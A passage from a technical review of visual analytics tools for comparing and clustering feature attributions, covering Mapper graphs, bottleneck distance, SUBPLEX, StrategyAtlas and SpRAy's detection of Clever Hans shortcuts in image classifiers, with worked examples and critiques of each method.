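3. Within each interval, cluster the cases by their attribution vectors. Each cluster becomes a node.
4. Draw an edge between two nodes if they have at least one case in common.

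An applicant with a predicted probability of 0.35 falls in both the second and third intervals, so they connect a node in one to a node in the other. If applicants with similar predictions always have similar explanations, each interval contains a single cluster and the graph is a line. If predictions between 0.30 and 0.70 have two kinds of explanation, the line splits in two and rejoins, leaving a hole in the graph, whereas a split that never rejoins forms a branch.

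The methods all explain the same model, so their graphs use the same lens, and differences between the graphs come from the attributions and the clustering. If the selected subgroup fills one node in the first method's graph but lies on both sides of a hole in the second method's graph, the second method separates applicants whose explanations are similar under the first. The analyst can then brush each side of the hole to see which features differ.

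### Choosing the settings by stability

The graph depends on the number of intervals, their overlap and the distance at which clusters stop merging. Too many intervals break it into fragments, and too few hide its structure. Solunke and colleagues fix the overlap at 0.4. To set the merging distance, they draw several subsamples of the attribution vectors, measure how far the most isolated case in each is from its nearest neighbour, and average the results. They then try a range of interval counts and keep the one whose graph changes least when they resample the cases and rebuild it.

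GALE measures this stability with 100 resamples. If $D$ summarises the original graph and $D^*$ a resampled one, it finds the distance $b$ for which

$$P\big(d(D,D^*)\ge b\big)=0.05$$

If 5 of the 100 resampled graphs are at least 0.08 from the original, $b$ is 0.08. If the distance between two methods is smaller than $b$, it could come from sampling alone.

A stable graph isn't necessarily informative. With only one interval, Mapper clusters all the cases at once, and the result could be very stable without showing how explanations vary with the prediction. Mountaineer also chooses the settings separately for each method, so one graph may look more detailed just because it has more intervals. Rebuilding both graphs with the same number of intervals is a simple way to check for this.

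The resampling took 12 to 14 seconds per method in Mountaineer's credit case, and the whole search was 18 to 100 times faster than GALE's. In the larger employment case it took 19 to 62 minutes per model.

### Bottleneck distance

To compare two graphs numerically, the software records where each separate piece, branch or hole begins and ends on the lens. A hole between predictions of 0.30 and 0.70 becomes the pair (0.30, 0.70). It then matches the pairs from one graph with those from the other. Matching $(s,e)$ with $(s',e')$ costs

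$$\max\big(|s-s'|,\;|e-e'|\big)$$

and leaving a pair unmatched costs half its length, $|e-s|/2$. The bottleneck distance is the largest single cost in the best available matching.

Suppose the second graph has a hole from 0.35 to 0.65. Matching it to the first graph's hole gives a distance of 0.05. If the second graph has no hole, the first graph's hole stays unmatched and the distance is 0.20. The distance can never exceed 0.5 because predicted probabilities run from 0 to 1.

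The attributions' units don't affect this distance, which makes it useful for spotting a method that behaves unusually. Xenopoulos and colleagues created data in which a case belonged to class 1 if any of its five features was zero. They explained the predictions with three methods, each with five baselines. Averaged over 20 such datasets, the three versions with a baseline of all zeros, which treats the only informative value as neutral, were the furthest from the others.

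But the bottleneck distance ignores which features the attributions belong to. Suppose a second method gives every applicant the first method's attributions with income and debt ratio swapped. The distances between applicants stay the same, so the clusters and the graph do too, and the bottleneck distance is 0, even though the two methods give different reasons for almost every decision. Reversing the sign of every attribution would also leave the bottleneck distance at 0.

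The distance depends only on the largest mismatch, so a graph with one hole and a graph with three holes of the same size are equally far from a graph with none. Two graphs that are both simple lines over the same range have a distance close to 0, whatever the attributions are. One of GALE's main results is a distance of 0.00 between LIME and SHAP on 10 of 14 datasets. The two methods may well agree on those datasets, but a distance of 0.00 isn't enough to show that they do.

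Xenopoulos and colleagues also compared LIME and SHAP with explainable boosting machines, models that add up a readable curve for each feature and some interactions. The distances reached 0.45 on diabetes and German credit data, close to the maximum. But a boosting machine explains its own predictions, while LIME and SHAP were explaining a neural network, so the distances reflect both differences between models and differences between explanations.

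### Bars rescaled from −5 to +5

Mountaineer's bar chart shows which features the attributions belong to. The rescaling that puts two methods on one axis is

$$\text{score}=5\times\frac{\phi}{\max|\phi|}$$

An attribution of 0.10 scores 1 if the largest attribution is 0.50. If the 0.50 belongs to a single outlier, removing that outlier might lower the largest attribution to 0.20, which would raise the score for the same 0.10 to 2.5.

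The same problem affects comparisons between methods. Two methods might agree on every applicant except one, for whom the first method gives an attribution of 0.50. In a subgroup that doesn't include this applicant, both methods have a mean attribution of −0.10 for debt ratio. The chart would show bars of −1 for the first method and −2.5 for the second, making debt ratio look far more important under the second.

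The rescaling multiplies all of a method's attributions by the same number, so it preserves their signs, their order and the ratios between them. An analyst can rely on those but not on differences in bar height between methods. Dividing by the 99th percentile instead of the maximum would make the heights less sensitive to outliers. Another option is to compute each feature's share of the total within the subgroup:

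$$\text{share}_j=\frac{\text{mean}\,|\phi_j|}{\sum_k \text{mean}\,|\phi_k|}$$

Dividing each mean absolute attribution by their sum turns 0.10, 0.06 and 0.04 into shares of 50%, 30% and 20%. An outlier outside the subgroup doesn't affect these shares. Shares don't show whether attributions are positive or negative, so the chart should also keep the signed means.

### The credit case

Solunke and colleagues tried Mountaineer on 9,871 applications for home-equity credit lines, a public dataset from the credit-scoring company FICO. A small neural network predicted whether each applicant would repay. They compared seven explanation methods, including LIME, Integrated Gradients, plain gradients and KernelSHAP, which estimates SHAP values with a weighted regression. The other three were:

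- Occlusion, which replaces one feature at a time with a baseline value and records the change in the prediction
- Gradient × Input, which multiplies each slope by the feature's value
- SmoothGrad, which averages the slopes over noisy copies of the case

The bottleneck distances separated plain gradients and SmoothGrad from the other five:

| | LIME, KernelSHAP, Occlusion, Integrated Gradients, Gradient × Input | Plain gradients, SmoothGrad |
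|---|---|---|
| Mapper graphs | Lines without branches or holes | One hole for plain gradients, three for SmoothGrad |
| Important features | Share of accounts never overdue, external risk score, average age of accounts, number of satisfactory accounts | Accounts close to their credit limit, months since the last credit inquiry, inquiries in the last six months |

The first list contains the top four features shared by the five methods. The second contains the three features in the gradient methods' top four that are not in the first. A credit inquiry is a lender's request to see someone's credit record, usually because the person has applied for a loan.

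The team brushed each side of the hole in the plain-gradient graph in turn to find its cause. Applicants on the first side had low values for months since the last inquiry, and this feature received the largest attribution. Applicants on the second side had higher values, and the feature received little attribution. The other features had similar values and attributions on both sides. All three holes in the SmoothGrad graph divided applicants in the same way, although SmoothGrad gave the feature less weight relative to the others.

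The sign of these attributions is easy to misread. The attribution for applicants with a recent inquiry was a positive gradient, which means that their predicted chance of repayment would rise if more months had passed since the inquiry, so the recent inquiry counted against them.

### Why both groups of methods can be right

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022), which used the same network and method settings earlier, explains why the methods divide in this way. For a linear model $f(x)=\sum_j w_jx_j$, plain gradients and SmoothGrad return the weight $w_j$, which is how fast the prediction changes with the feature. The other five methods return $w_jx_j$, the weight times the applicant's value, which is how much the feature contributes compared with a value of zero.

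Han and colleagues scaled every feature from 0 to 1, so zero was the lowest value in the data. Applicants with low values for months since the last inquiry were therefore close to the baseline, and the five methods had little to attribute to that feature. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), which studies flood detection in radar images, also describes how parts of an input that match the baseline can get low attributions even when they are important.

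A hypothetical model shows how much the baseline matters. Suppose the predicted probability rises by 2 per unit of the scaled feature until the feature reaches 0.10, for a total increase of 0.20, and then stays flat.

| Applicant | Scaled value | Gradient | Integrated Gradients, baseline 0 | Integrated Gradients, baseline 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent inquiry | 0.05 | 2 | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| Older inquiry | 0.80 | 0 | +0.20 | 0 |

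The gradient and both Integrated Gradients results describe the model correctly, although they differ. The gradient shows that the feature matters only for the applicant with the recent inquiry. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 gives the larger attribution to the other applicant. With a baseline of 0.40, it shows a penalty for the recent inquiry and nothing for the older one.

Solunke and colleagues conclude that methods based on gradient times input can't detect a feature that matters only at low values. This conclusion is too strong, because Integrated Gradients detects the feature here with a different baseline. In other cases the gradient itself misses an important feature because the model's output has already levelled off.

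Sarpong and Commey propose that a disagreement between methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods use the same baseline, the same kind of changes to the input and the same definition of a missing feature. By this standard, the split in the credit case reflects differences between the methods more than the network's behavior. The five-to-two majority is also weak evidence, because the five methods estimate similar quantities. Adding more methods of the same kind would enlarge the majority without adding much evidence.

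The results of fidelity tests depend on how the tester changes the inputs, so they don't settle which method is best. Han and colleagues explained 100 predictions of a network that estimates life expectancy, then altered the features that each method ranked as least important. If a ranking is good, the prediction should stay almost unchanged. The five methods did best when the features were replaced with zero, but plain gradients and SmoothGrad did best when random noise was added instead.

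They also prove that no method can be best everywhere. If a linear explanation is accurate for one set of changes to the input, there is another set for which its worst error is at least as large as the smallest worst-case error any linear formula can achieve over all inputs. They still recommend gradients and SmoothGrad for continuous data, because these recover the weights of a linear model. That is a good reason if the analyst wants to know how the prediction responds to small changes, but the weights alone are not enough to divide one applicant's prediction into contributions.

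*GRANITE* (2026) instead searches for regions of the data where explanations agree. It counts two explanations as disagreeing only if they differ because of how they replace missing features or handle interactions. Comparing attributions is safer in a subgroup inside such a region because the result depends less on the choice of method.

The credit case also has a data problem, because FICO's dataset uses negative codes for special values. *Consumer-Driven Explanations for Machine Learning Decisions* (2020) removed 588 rows that contained only −9, which left 9,871 rows, the same number as in Mountaineer's case study. The codes −7 and −8 were therefore probably still in the column for months since the last inquiry, where the network would have treated them as very low values.

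*What is Different Between These Datasets?* (2024) interprets −8 as no known recent inquiry. *Consumer-Driven Explanations* concludes from repayment rates that −7 most likely means an inquiry within the last seven days, while *TIP* (2017) takes it to mean no inquiries or no late payments. The applicants with "low values" may therefore include people with a very recent inquiry and people with none. Rebuilding the graphs without the coded rows would show whether the hole remains. Until then, the recency of the last inquiry is only a plausible explanation for the hole.

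### The employment case

In a second case study, Solunke and colleagues kept the explanation method mostly fixed and varied the model. Using census survey data on 159,299 adults in New York State, they trained six models to predict whether a person was employed. Logistic regression was 71.9% accurate, and the other five (a support vector machine, a random forest, a neural network, AdaBoost and XGBoost) were between 76.2% and 77.0%. They used coefficients to explain the logistic regression model and LIME to explain the others.

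The lens now differs between graphs because each model makes its own predictions. In the support vector machine's graph, for example, many people fall into two nodes because the model gave them similar high probabilities. This difference comes from the predictions and could appear even if the attributions were the same.

The bottleneck distances are hard to interpret for the same reason. The closest pair was logistic regression and the neural network, although their explanations were not alike. Logistic regression has the same coefficients for everyone, so its graph can't have a branch, while the neural network's graph had one. Years of schooling was among the neural network's important features but ranked only seventh for logistic regression. (Even that ranking needs care. If age is in years, its coefficient is the effect of a single year, which isn't comparable with the coefficient of a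 yes-or-no feature.)

The four models other than logistic regression and the support vector machine each had a branch at low predicted probabilities that contained the same people. They were mostly young, unmarried men with less schooling than average, and almost none had a job. Age had a negative attribution in the population as a whole, but in this branch its attribution was positive, and it was the most important feature under all four models. This is probably because employment rises with age among young adults and falls later as people retire. Logistic regression has only one coefficient for age, so it can't represent both trends without extra terms, and it predicted that everyone in the branch was employed.

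AdaBoost had another low-probability branch of young people with cognitive difficulty and above-average schooling. Only 10% of them were employed, and AdaBoost predicted that none were. In the explanations for this group, cognitive difficulty was important for the neural network and the support vector machine, had little importance for AdaBoost, and had none for the random forest or XGBoost. These differences don't show which model is right about the labour market. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) finds that attributions can differ by model type even when the models make the same predictions.

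This branch led the team to check the predictions for everyone with cognitive difficulty. The test set contained 2,745 such people, of whom 14.5%, or about 398, were employed. The false-negative rate is the share of employed people whom a model wrongly predicts to be out of work:

| Model | False-negative rate | Employed people correctly identified, out of about 398 |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, support vector machine, AdaBoost | About 95% | About 20 |
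| Neural network, XGBoost | 80% | About 80 |
| Random forest | 74% | About 103 |

Accuracy would hide this. False-positive rates were below 3%, so even logistic regression was right for at least 83% of the group, well above its overall accuracy of 71.9%. A model that predicted that nobody with cognitive difficulty had a job would be right 85.5% of the time.

Solunke and colleagues don't give the false-negative rates for everyone else, but the overall figures limit how high they could be. About 57% of the people in the data were employed. Even if every XGBoost error were a false negative, its overall false-negative rate would be about 40%, half its rate for people with cognitive difficulty. For logistic regression, the limit is about 49%, compared with 95% for people with cognitive difficulty. The gap between the two groups is therefore large for all six models.

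The false-negative rates are findings about accuracy, and an analyst could have found them without attributions by filtering the predictions and outcomes on cognitive difficulty. Logistic regression's mistakes about the young men are also findings about accuracy and could have been found without attributions. The findings about explanations are that the attribution for age changes sign in the young men's branch and that the models disagree about the importance of cognitive difficulty. The Mapper graph drew attention to a group that the team then checked with ordinary methods.

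The rates also don't show why the models fail. Suppose a model can't distinguish the employed members of a group from the rest, and correctly gives each member a 14.5% chance of being employed. With a cut-off of 50%, it will predict that none are employed. Solunke and colleagues say that the result would indicate discrimination if the models were used for decisions such as lending. The people affected would be harmed whatever the cause, but the remedy depends on whether the problem is the cut-off, missing information or the way the model uses cognitive difficulty.

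### Matching the graphs automatically

Mountaineer draws its two graphs independently, so the same cases can appear at the left of one and the right of the other. The user has to find the matching regions by brushing. *TopoAlign* (Yan, Sevastjanova and colleagues, May 2026) presents a tool that matches regions systematically. It connects nodes in different graphs if they share cases, and weights each connection by the number of shared cases divided by the number that appear in at least one of the two nodes. If two nodes contain 60 and 50 applicants and have 40 in common, the weight is 40/70 = 0.57.

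The software then arranges both graphs at once by minimising

$$E_1+E_2+\lambda\sum_{i,j}w_{ij}\,\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^2$$

where $E_1$ and $E_2$ are lower when each graph is easy to read, $w_{ij}$ is the weight of a connection, and $y_i$ and $y_j$ are the positions of the two nodes. A higher $\lambda$ pulls matching nodes closer together before the software separates the graphs and displays them side by side. It also clusters the combined graph to find matching regions and sorts these into five patterns. Applied to two explanation methods, the patterns would mean:

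| Pattern | Meaning |
|---|---|
| One-to-one | Both methods group the same applicants together |
| Fan-out | The second method splits a group from the first |
| Fan-in | The second method merges several groups from the first |
| Crossing | The methods divide the same applicants along different lines |
| Vanishing or appearing | A group exists under only one method |

Yan and colleagues have applied TopoAlign to the internal representations of neural networks, not to attributions. In one fan-out, uses of the word "like" with two different meanings formed a single group after two rounds of training, when the model classified 64.5% of them correctly. After six rounds, they formed two groups and the model classified them all correctly. The method needs only two Mapper graphs of the same cases, so it should also work for attributions. But the default lens is the length of each vector, which depends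 on the units of the attributions. Predicted probability would be a better lens for comparing explanations of one model.

The matches depend on the settings. With the default weights, the software divided one connected part of a graph into seven matching regions. When the team gave more weight to the connections within that graph, the software produced one region instead. The number of matches is therefore not a reliable measure of agreement. Like the bottleneck distance, the matches depend on which cases are grouped together, not on which features explain them, so regions can match one-to-one and still have different explanations.

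### Setting rules beside attributions

*XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) compares attributions with the rules inside a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. Each path through a tree is a rule, such as "loan longer than 24 months and savings below 100 marks". XALIGN divides every feature into ranges and shows the mean attribution in each range as a colour, with separate panels for LIME, KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP, a fast version of SHAP for tree models. A square on top of the colour shows how many rules for the selected class include that range.

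The display separates low values from high ones, so it can show patterns that one bar per feature hides, such as an inquiry that matters only if it is recent. The controls select features, classes and ranges rather than groups of people, so an analyst studying a subgroup would have to load only that subgroup's attributions. Even then, the rule counts would still describe the whole forest.

In a test of XALIGN on 1,000 German credit applicants, the three attribution methods and the rules broadly agreed in linking long loans, large loans and savings below 100 marks to bad credit risk. For other instalment plans, the three attribution methods agreed with each other, but the rules showed the opposite effect. The attribution methods disagreed about age. TreeSHAP and LIME showed an effect across much of the age range, while KernelSHAP values were close to zero except for the youngest applicants.

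The disagreement about age is worth investigating because TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP both estimate Shapley values. If they handle hidden features in the same way, they should give nearly the same answer, so the likely causes are different settings or too few samples for KernelSHAP. For the same reason, agreement between these two methods is weaker evidence than agreement between two unrelated ones.

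A conflict between rules and attributions is harder to interpret. A rule that applies to three applicants counts as much as one that applies to three hundred, so a feature can appear in many rules and barely affect most predictions. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues saw this in a second case study, on weather data, where the minimum height of a cloud event had high rule counts but attributions close to zero. Weighting each rule by the number of cases that satisfy it would make rule counts and attributions easier to compare. XALIGN users also have to judge agreement by eye, and its designers warn that agreement between methods doesn't make the model correct or fair.

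## Finding subgroups from the attributions themselves

A Mapper graph groups cases by their attributions, but only among cases with similar predictions. An analyst can also cluster all the attribution vectors at once to find subgroups. The bank might discover a group of applicants whose predictions depend almost entirely on debt ratio, without anyone writing a condition or drawing around points.

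### How SUBPLEX forms its groups

SUBPLEX runs as a widget inside a Jupyter notebook. The analyst gives it a table of attributions and a clustering algorithm, and then works through these steps:

1. K-means divides the cases into as many clusters as the analyst asks for. It places that number of centres, assigns each case to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its cases, and repeats until the clusters settle.
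2. UMAP draws an attribution projection, with a colour for each cluster.
3. The widget scores every feature and suggests the six with the highest scores.
4. The analyst marks some features as important, from the suggestions or from their own knowledge.
5. The widget recomputes the clusters and the projection with more weight on the marked features.
6. The analyst compares the clusters in a table with one row per feature, which contains the mean attribution in each cluster and a histogram of the individual values.

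Yuan and colleagues added the fourth and fifth steps, known as steering, because attributions are sparse and noisy, so a distance that treats every feature equally can hide the groups. Suppose two groups of applicants differ by 0.20 in their attributions for debt ratio. This adds 0.04 to the squared distance between members of different groups. If 50 unimportant features have random attributions with a standard deviation of 0.03, together they add about 0.09 to the squared distance between any two applicants, more than twice what debt ratio adds.

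### Scoring the features

The suggestions come from three scores. For feature $j$ and clusters $C$ with $n_C$ cases each, they are

$$\text{consistency}_j=\sum_C\frac{n_C}{\mathrm{Var}_C(\phi_j)}$$

$$\text{separation}_j=\text{variance of the cluster means of }\phi_j$$

$$\text{importance}_j=\max_C\,\mathrm{mean}_C(\phi_j)$$

A feature scores well if its attributions are similar within each cluster, different between clusters, and large in at least one of them. SUBPLEX rescales each score to between 0 and 1 and adds them up.

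The published formulas can give odd results. Suppose the bank has two clusters of 100 applicants, and the lowest and highest values of each score become 0 and 1:

| Feature | Mean in cluster 1 | Mean in cluster 2 | Standard deviation in each | Consistency | Separation | Importance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio | −0.30 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Income | +0.10 | +0.02 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.07 | 1 | 1.07 |
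| Weekday of application | +0.001 | +0.001 | 0.001 | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 1.01 |

Debt ratio separates the clusters far better than the other features but comes last, because its attributions are negative and the importance score uses the highest signed mean, which is 0 here. With absolute means, its total would be 2. The weekday, which the model barely uses, gets the top score for consistency because tiny attributions have tiny variances. If a feature's LIME attributions are all zero in a cluster, the formula divides by zero. Dividing each variance by the feature's overall variance first would remove the advantage of tiny attributions.

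The scores also depend on the current clusters. A feature that happens to separate the first K-means clusters gets a high score, so an analyst who accepts the suggestions will tend to make those clusters more distinct.

### What the weighting does

After steering, the distance between cases $a$ and $b$ is

$$d(a,b)=\sqrt{0.9\sum_{j\in S}\big(\phi_j(a)-\phi_j(b)\big)^2+0.1\sum_{j\notin S}\big(\phi_j(a)-\phi_j(b)\big)^2}$$

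where $S$ is the set of chosen features. The weights of 0.9 and 0.1 are defaults.

Suppose the attributions of two applicants differ by 0.2 for debt ratio and 0.3 for income. The squares are 0.04 and 0.09, so debt ratio accounts for 31% of the squared distance. If the analyst chooses debt ratio, the weighted squares are 0.036 and 0.009, and its share rises to 80%. Multiplying the debt-ratio column by three before clustering would have the same effect.

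K-means will then split the applicants, and UMAP will arrange them, mostly by their attributions for debt ratio. If the clusters look clearer after steering, that is therefore partly a result of the weighting itself. The match between the colours and the positions doesn't independently confirm the clusters either, because both come from the same weighted distance.

Steering can still reveal real structure. If the attributions for debt ratio fall into two separate levels, extra weight on that feature can expose a gap that noise was hiding. If the analyst chooses only one feature, though, a histogram of its attributions would show the same gap without clustering. Steering is more useful with several features, because separate histograms don't show which combinations occur. The most informative differences between the resulting clusters are in features the analyst did not choose, since the weighting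 reduces their influence on the clustering.

### The wine example

Yuan and colleagues demonstrate steering on a synthetic wine-classification dataset. They trained a random forest and plotted its SHAP values, which formed three groups that they treated as the correct answer. They then explained the same forest with LIME. Each LIME vector had 52 entries, most of them at or near zero. (The original wine data have 13 chemical measurements, and LIME by default divides each into four ranges, which would account for the 52.) Neither the projection nor the clustering of these vectors showed clear groups.

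The team then gave more weight to the entries for proline, an amino acid, and three groups appeared in both. The clusters came from DBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense regions without the user setting the number of clusters in advance. Three clusters from DBSCAN are better evidence than three from K-means, which always returns the number the user requests.

The example shows that steering can recover structure that is hard to see in high-dimensional attributions. But the team already knew that the forest relied mainly on proline and that there should be three groups. An analyst with an unfamiliar model knows neither and has to rely on the feature scores or guess.

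### The loan scenario

Yuan and colleagues also describe how a model developer might use SUBPLEX to check a loan model before deployment. The model is a support vector machine that predicts defaults with 73.6% accuracy. The developer has SHAP values for 1,975 applicants and 22 features. The first clusters overlap in the projection. She accepts three suggested features (average months in file, unpaid balance and months since the last late payment) and adds two of her own (the number of satisfactory accounts and the record of paying bills on time). The clusters then separate more clearly.

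Five of 22 features would make up 23% of the squared distance if all features varied equally. The weighting raises that to 73%.

The developer next finds that average months in file has a strong influence in one cluster and unpaid balance in another. She had just chosen both features, so she could expect some difference like this. She also brushes the applicants on the boundaries between clusters and finds that the time since the last credit inquiry matters much more for them than for the others. She had not chosen that feature, so the weighting can't explain this difference.

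One of her checks doesn't use the clusters. She suspects that average months in file matters most when it is below 50 or above 120, so she writes a query for each range and compares the attributions. The extreme values do have stronger effects, as she suspected. But the same would be true of a linear model, because its SHAP values are proportional to the distance from the average, so the result shows little about this particular model.

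The data come from the same FICO dataset as Mountaineer's credit case, and 1,975 is a fifth of that study's 9,871 rows, so the negative codes for special values are probably still present. The number of months since the last late payment had a strong influence in all three clusters, but some of that influence could come from the codes for people who had never paid late.

### The tweet scenario

The second scenario uses a language model that classifies tweets as positive, negative or neutral with 72% accuracy. Each word is a feature. Computing SHAP values for 12,284 test tweets took more than an hour and produced about 17,000 columns, which the analyst cut to 137 by dropping common words and words with low SHAP values. SUBPLEX then took about 17 seconds to cluster and project the reduced data.

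The analyst asks for ten clusters and sees no clear structure. After he chooses "thank", "love", "good" and "bad", the clusters separate well. Some depend mostly on one word, such as "love" or "bad", and others on a combination, such as "love" and "like". One cluster includes the word "supremacist", and the tweets in it are mostly complaints.

A word that isn't in a tweet has no attribution there, so a cluster that depends on "love" mostly contains tweets with that word. A text search would find most of them. Clustering is more useful when tweets contain the same word but the model gives it different weight, or when different words occur together.

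The analyst also notices that "woman" has high SHAP values in some clusters and wonders whether the model has learned a bias. Only about 50 tweets contain the word or a variant, and it is extremely important in 10 of them. Yuan and colleagues rightly say these are too few to conclude that the model is biased.

More tweets alone wouldn't settle the question, because the SHAP values are computed for whichever class the model predicted. A high value for "woman" can mean that the word pushed the prediction towards "negative" in one tweet and towards "positive" in another. An analyst looking for bias should compute attributions for the same class, such as "negative", in every tweet.

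### StrategyAtlas: describing a cluster

Once a cluster exists, somebody has to work out what its members have in common. Collaris and van Wijk (2022), in *StrategyAtlas*, present a system that focuses on this step. It projects the attributions and treats each cluster as a "strategy", meaning a group of cases that the model handles in its own way. The analyst can describe a cluster with three displays:

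- A heat map colours the projection by the attributions of a single feature.
- Density plots show how the values of many features are distributed in the cluster.
- A decision tree gives conditions that separate the cluster from the rest of the data.

In the earlier lending model, applicants R and S had very different finances but the same attribution vector. A heat map for income would give everyone in their cluster the same colour. The density plot would show incomes spread widely above 80 thousand dollars, and the decision tree would produce roughly the rule `income >= 80 AND debt_ratio <= 0.40 AND years_in_job >= 5`. The bank could then save this condition as a query.

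The tree is also a rough test of the cluster. If it needs dozens of branches to separate the cluster, or often misclassifies applicants, the cluster has no simple description in terms of the input features, though it might still be real.

Separate clusters of attributions don't show that a model has separate procedures for different people, so calling them "strategies" can be misleading. The lending model adds up the same three effects for every applicant, but its thresholds put R and Q in different clusters.

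Collaris and van Wijk worked with a large insurance company on a model for automatically deciding which applications to accept. The company's data scientists used the clusters to understand the model and then improved the production version. The case shows that professionals could act on what they found, but it is weaker evidence that they needed the clusters, because people who examine a model closely often find ways to improve it.

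### SpRAy: clustering explanations of images

Clustering attributions is especially useful for images, because nobody can write an SQL condition for "has a watermark in the corner" unless someone has already labelled the watermarks. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen et al., 2019) introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) for this purpose. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching people's reactions, and researchers use the name for models that get the right answer from an irrelevant cue.

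SpRAy starts with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an attribution method that passes a prediction backwards through a neural network. Each neuron $j$ divides its relevance $R_j$ among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to their contributions $z_{ij}$:

$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'}z_{i'j}}\,R_j$$

If a neuron has a relevance of 0.6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, they receive 0.4 and 0.2. The process ends at the pixels, whose values form a heat map and add up to the prediction. SpRAy then has four more steps, usually for one class of images at a time:

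1. Shrink the heat maps to the same small size.
2. Link each map to its nearest neighbours to form a network.
3. Find groups in the network by spectral clustering.
4. Plot the maps with t-SNE, which is optional.

Spectral clustering uses the matrix $L=D-A$. An entry of $A$ is 1 if two maps are linked and 0 otherwise, and $D$ lists the number of links for each map. $L$ has one zero eigenvalue for each separate group. Suppose five heat maps form a linked trio and a linked pair. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2, 3 and 3, so there are two groups. If a weak link of weight 0.1 joins the trio to the pair, the second eigenvalue rises to only about 0.08. The large jump after it, called an eigengap, still indicates two groups. Real heat maps rarely form completely separate groups, so analysts look for eigengaps rather than exact zeros.

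### The horse tag and the aeroplane border

Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard set of 9,963 photographs. One of their models was a Fisher vector classifier, an older type that is not a deep neural network. SpRAy divided the classifier's explanations for horse photographs into four clusters. In one, the classifier relied on the horse and rider, in another on wooden hurdles and other riding equipment, and in the remaining two on a source tag, a line of text naming the website the photograph came from. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag.

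The team checked this by editing images. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the classifier's prediction of "horse" but barely affected the prediction of a neural network trained for the same task. Adding the tag to a photograph of a Ferrari changed the classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

The tag produced two clusters because its position differed between portrait and landscape photographs. SpRAy compares heat maps region by region, so the same cue in two places looks like two cues. The number of clusters can therefore differ from the number of cues a model uses, and a cue whose position varies from image to image might not form a cluster at all.

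The neural network is a better example of discovery, because the researchers had already found the source tag by looking at individual heat maps. The network required square images, so the software padded the edges of photographs that weren't square. In aeroplane photographs the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to treat it as a sign of an aeroplane. Nobody had noticed this when examining heat maps for all 20 classes by hand. Large gaps in the eigenvalues for aeroplanes led the team to the cluster, and changing the padding then strongly affected the network's output.

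### CoRelAy and ViRelAy

*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) extended SpRAy by running t-SNE or UMAP on the eigenvectors from the spectral clustering instead of on the heat maps. The plot then matches the clusters more closely, but as with SUBPLEX, this is partly because both are computed from the same numbers.

*Software for dataset-wide XAI* (Anders, Neumann and colleagues, 2026) describes three open-source packages that cover the whole process. Zennit computes the attributions for models written in PyTorch. CoRelAy clusters and projects them, and can try many settings in one run, such as every number of clusters from 2 to about 20. It stores intermediate results, so users can change the clustering without repeating the earlier steps. ViRelAy displays the results in a web browser.

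ViRelAy shows the projection in the middle of the screen, coloured by cluster, with the eigenvalues beside it. When the user draws a rectangle around some points, the corresponding images appear below, as they are, as heat maps, or with the heat maps laid over them. The user can share the selection and settings through a link or a downloaded file.

ViRelAy displays only the first 20 selected images, according to *Features* in its online documentation. If 5% of the images in a large selection had a watermark, 20 chosen at random would include no watermarked ones 36% of the time. Making smaller selections from different parts of a cluster reduces that risk.

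Anders and colleagues repeated the horse analysis with these tools. The plot for horses had several small clusters away from the main one. The images in one small cluster all had a copyright notice at the bottom, where the heat maps were brightest. Images in the other small clusters had slightly different notices. The plot for birds had no outlying clusters.

In an earlier version of the paper, Anders, Neumann and colleagues (2021) wrote that the bird plot could mean the classifier had learned a "coherent and robust" strategy. The 2026 version says only that the attributions are broadly similar, which is all the plot can show. A classifier that recognised every bird by the sky behind it would also produce similar attributions and an equally even plot.

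The packages are in good condition for research software. All three have documentation for version 1.0.0 and automated tests. Two other attribution libraries in the paper's comparison, TorchRay and DeepExplain, are no longer maintained. CoRelAy can process any table of numbers, including a bank's SHAP values, but ViRelAy is designed for images, so the bank would need a different tool to view the clusters.

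### When SpRAy misses the cue

Anders and colleagues tested their implementation on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They trained networks to tell two classes apart, after adding a grey square of 2 × 2 pixels to half the images of one class. Every network did worse than its counterpart trained without the square when the square appeared on the other class, so the networks had learned to use it. The team expected the SpRAy clusters for these networks to be easier to separate with a straight line, a property analysts use to decide which classes to inspect first. This was clearly true in some of the ten settings but not all, even though the cue was simple and always in the same corner.

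Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, ran a harder test. They took nine versions of five image datasets, each with a known irrelevant cue, and tried to use SpRAy to identify the images that had it. They varied the network layer, the number of eigenvalues and the clustering algorithm, and marked clusters by hand in ViRelAy when necessary. Four of the nine versions never produced usable labels. Some of the others produced them only after extensive tuning, and Delzer and Bender doubt that someone who didn't already know the cue could have found the same clusters.

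Two of the failures involved a watermark on photographs of faces and a colour difference between tissue samples from two hospitals. In both cases, the cue matched the correct class in 98% of the images, leaving only 10 exceptions among the 500 images of each class. SpRAy did produce usable labels for the same cues when one class was evenly split between images with and without the cue.

The networks relied more heavily on the cue in the versions where SpRAy failed. Their average accuracy across the four combinations of class and cue was 51% for the faces and 55% for the tissue, compared with 50% for guessing. In the evenly split versions, it was 59% and 75%. When almost every image in a class has the same cue, there may be too few exceptions to form a second cluster. However, SpRAy worked in both versions of a simple artificial dataset of coloured squares.

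The other two failures occurred on versions of a hair-colour dataset in which the irrelevant cue was the person's gender. The signs of gender are spread across the face, from the eyebrows to the chin, so the explanations shared no single region that could define a cluster.

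## What a two-dimensional projection can wrongly suggest

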